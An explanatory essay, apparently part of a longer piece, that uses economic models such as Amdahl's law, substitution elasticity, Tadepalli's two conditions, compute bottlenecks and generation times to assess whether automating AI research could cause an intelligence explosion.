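Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with nine spent on coding and running experiments and one on choosing the question and judging the result. If AI does the nine weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes a week, so the overall speed-up can't exceed ten times.

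In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work in general, treating the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also assists people with much of the remaining work.

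Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. If experiments become almost free, a team might run a thousand of them instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. How much this helps depends on how well one kind of work can replace another.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, a company minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the other is. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

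Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and AI multiplies the output of the first while the second stays the same. The standard formula gives these totals, where 1 is the output before AI:

| σ | First task multiplied by 10 | First task unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | Unlimited |

There is some historical evidence that tasks are complements in the wider economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing kinds of machine had kept improving, about 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That makes sense if output is soon limited by the tasks people still do, however good the machines become. But the estimate assumes that tasks are complements (σ below one), so it can't confirm that they are.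 Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to identify the automated tasks, a step they call heroic.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research. He objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, a company divides a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips among many complementary research tasks.

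AI can improve in two ways. Capability, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the number of chips gives effective compute, X, which Tadepalli measures in human researchers. If a company employs L people, its research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

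This is easier to follow with σ at 0.5, when it reduces to:

1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/L

The formula holds while people work only on tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do so many tasks that its chips would be spread too thinly, people go back to doing some of them, and capacity is L + X. The next table shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, again with σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited |
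|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 10,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, adding AI labour soon stops helping, because progress is limited by how fast people do the other half. When there is only as much AI labour as human labour, teaching AI more tasks doesn't help either.

An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. The efficiency condition is the one from the previous section, that λ × η / β must be above one. The capability condition is:

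λ × μ / ((1−σ) × β) > 1

Here μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks when the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent. As before, λ measures how well parallel effort adds up, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The condition is easier to meet when σ is close to one, because the tasks left to people are then less of a bottleneck. In this model the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, but growth can still accelerate without end.

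### What the data say about the two conditions

Tadepalli estimates each condition as a ratio of growth rates. Better algorithms make AI about 2.5 times as efficient every year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore grows slightly faster than the research effort behind it, which gives his ratio of 1.07 in the previous section.

He bases his capability estimate on METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the ratio to about 4.

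On these figures, slow gains in AI efficiency are a bigger obstacle than missing skills. Each time cumulative research doubles, the limit set by human tasks rises about 11-fold, but AI becomes only 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up.

Nobody has measured σ for research tasks in AI, and Tadepalli takes his value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. But his conclusion about capability would hold even if σ were zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability ratio would be about 1.35, which is still above one.

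To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The figure also depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

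Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a method that doesn't require a list of tasks. They estimate that each 1 per cent increase in research effort has raised algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, which corresponds to about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capability index. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, that 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, so each full point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

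In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so this works out at 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for an intelligence explosion, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The average could hide a recent change. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. If the last eight points only doubled productivity, the figure would again be 9 per cent.

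### If AI never learns one skill

Now suppose AI gets stuck, and people have to do a tenth of research tasks for ever. Tadepalli's model gives a ceiling on research capacity, even with unlimited effective compute:

ceiling = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

| σ | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times human capacity | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
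| 0.61 | 6 times | 366 times | About 134,000 times |

The top row matches Amdahl's law. If people used to cover every task and now cover only a tenth of them, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The ceilings are higher in the other rows because plentiful work on the tasks AI does partly makes up for scarce work on the tasks left to people.

No company has unlimited effective compute, but a large part of the gain needs much less. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks and σ is 0.61, AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff would give about 207 times the capacity of the humans alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could supply the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI reaches expert level, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and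 that OpenAI would stop using the chips for anything else.

A hundredfold rise in capacity would speed up progress by less than a hundredfold, because some of the extra work would be duplicated. With the previous section's values of 0.5 for λ and 0.25 for β, progress would be ten times as fast at any given level of AI technology. If that level would have doubled in the first year without the extra capacity, 13 doublings would take about four and a half years instead of 45. By then, new ideas would be so hard to find that growth would be back near its original rate.

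As long as σ is below one, a single skill that AI never learns therefore rules out endless acceleration. But in this example, AI technology becomes more than 8,000 times as advanced before growth slows to its old pace.

### The last missing skill

If research needs every skill, the last one to arrive can bring the biggest jump. The participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group thought a sudden jump was harder to imagine if skills arrive at different times, which is reasonable if each skill contributes separately.

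Suppose AI research needs ten equally important skills, σ is 0.5, and a company already has AI labour worth 1,000 times its staff.

| Skills AI has | Research capacity (human staff alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 25 |
| 9 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,001 |

The first skill raises capacity by 23 per cent, and the tenth multiplies it by almost 11. With σ at zero, the tenth would multiply it by about 100. With λ at 0.5, multiplying capacity by 11 makes progress only about 3.3 times as fast.

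Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in their simulations of the American economy. In the faster of their two scenarios, the whole economy grows the way the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. In the slower scenario, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. They fitted both scenarios to decades of past automation, so the dates may be much too late if AI spreads faster than earlier machines did.

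Research capacity jumps only if plenty of AI labour is already available when AI learns the missing skill, and only if that skill takes little computing power. If AI can do the tenth skill but needs 100 times as much computing power for it as for the others, capacity rises from 93 to about 305 instead of 1,001. The jump also shrinks if the last skill is a collection of smaller tasks that AI learns one by one over several years. "Choosing a research direction" could easily be such a collection, so a steep rise seems more likely than a single jump.

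The same kind of bottleneck can make progress stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it can't improve use up most of the computing power. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed. A stall doesn't necessarily mean that AI has reached its limits, because gaining one more skill could start another spurt.

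### One time horizon for every task

Tadepalli's estimate for capability assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, which the bundle view rejects. Since he has no full list of AI research tasks, he ranks them by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. This treats any two tasks that take a day as equally hard for AI, even if one is fixing a program and the other is judging whether a surprising result is real.

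Real models have much shorter horizons for some kinds of work than for others, and METR's tests suggest that research judgement lags behind coding. Suppose 90 per cent of research hours resemble METR's software tasks, and the other 10 per cent need a skill that AI lacks completely. When AI can do 99 per cent of the software-like work, someone who looked only at that work would put α at 0.99, but the correct figure for all the research is 0.89. With σ at 0.5, that lowers the ceiling from 10,000 times human capacity to 84 times.

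If the weaker skill's horizon stays a fixed time behind but grows equally fast, an explosion comes later and the capability condition doesn't change. If its horizon grows more slowly, this skill eventually makes up nearly all the work left for people, and whether the condition holds depends only on how fast that horizon grows. On Tadepalli's central figures, the condition fails if the horizon of any essential skill takes more than about 15 months to double (3.45 times 131 days). Self-driving would be too slow, since its reliability doubled about every 20 months, but AI research doesn't require driving.

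Nobody has measured the doubling time for skills such as choosing research questions, which is a serious gap in the case for an explosion. Evidence on long tasks is limited even for software. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over the remaining work comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) raises a more basic objection to using time horizons as a measure of intelligence. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task METR tests, however long, but it could still lack creativity or be unable to learn from a few examples.

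The weaker skills matter for an intelligence explosion only if AI research needs them. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones don't. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in both, and expect rapid progress in software and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields.

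### Research also needs chips

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips they would need to test their ideas. If ideas need testing, a shortage of computing power would hold back research as a missing skill would, except that AI couldn't fix it by learning. For example, a company could have a million excellent AI researchers but no chips to run their experiments on.

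Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ between researchers and computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above one.

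But experiments may have to grow along with the models. If a company gets ten times as many research chips, but training its leading model also takes ten times as much computing power, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

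Whether full automation of research leads to an explosion depends heavily on which estimate is used. If σ is above one, it does so whenever λ is greater than β. If σ is below one, it does so only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI advances. But if β were negative, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it had changed. Their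 first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 and crossing the threshold when they calculated the price of computing differently.

Small experiments could ease the shortage. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. This gain happens only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's model the bottleneck remains unless researchers keep learning to predict from ever smaller tests. AI researchers might manage that, and Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some results from very small models. A company can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, though building data centres takes much longer than copying software.

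### How long each round takes

More chips can't remove every delay, because some steps have to happen one after another. The philosopher Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI to the improved AI that does the next round of research. He shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

In the earlier example, successive doublings took 12 months, then six, then three, and the formula went to infinity after two years. Suppose instead that each doubling needs one round of improvement, and a round can never take less than three months. Once the doubling time reaches three months, it stops shrinking, and the level grows 16-fold each year.

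Growth could accelerate again if each round brought a larger gain. AI might double its level in one round, quadruple it in the next and multiply it by 16 in the one after that. This is faster than any steady percentage growth, but the level is still finite after any finite number of rounds. But if each round took half as long as the one before, the level would go to infinity in a finite time, even if every round added the same small amount. A falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that AI is heading for infinity in a finite time.

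The difference matters for forecasts of a software explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay at their recent level and no other bottleneck appears. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about two weeks. But companies can currently take three months or more to train a leading model, so several of the later doublings would have to happen in the time one training run now takes. Doublings that short are possible only if training becomes much faster, or if most of the improvements can be added to an existing model.

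Amdahl's law also applies here. If each generation takes three months of research and three months of training, AI that does the research instantly only halves the total time. Some loops are much shorter, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, which can take seconds. Ord doubts that these loops can go far alone, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Other loops are much longer, such as designing a new generation of chipmaking machines, which can take decades.

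Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaces people in the loop, settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast and growth never accelerated further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.
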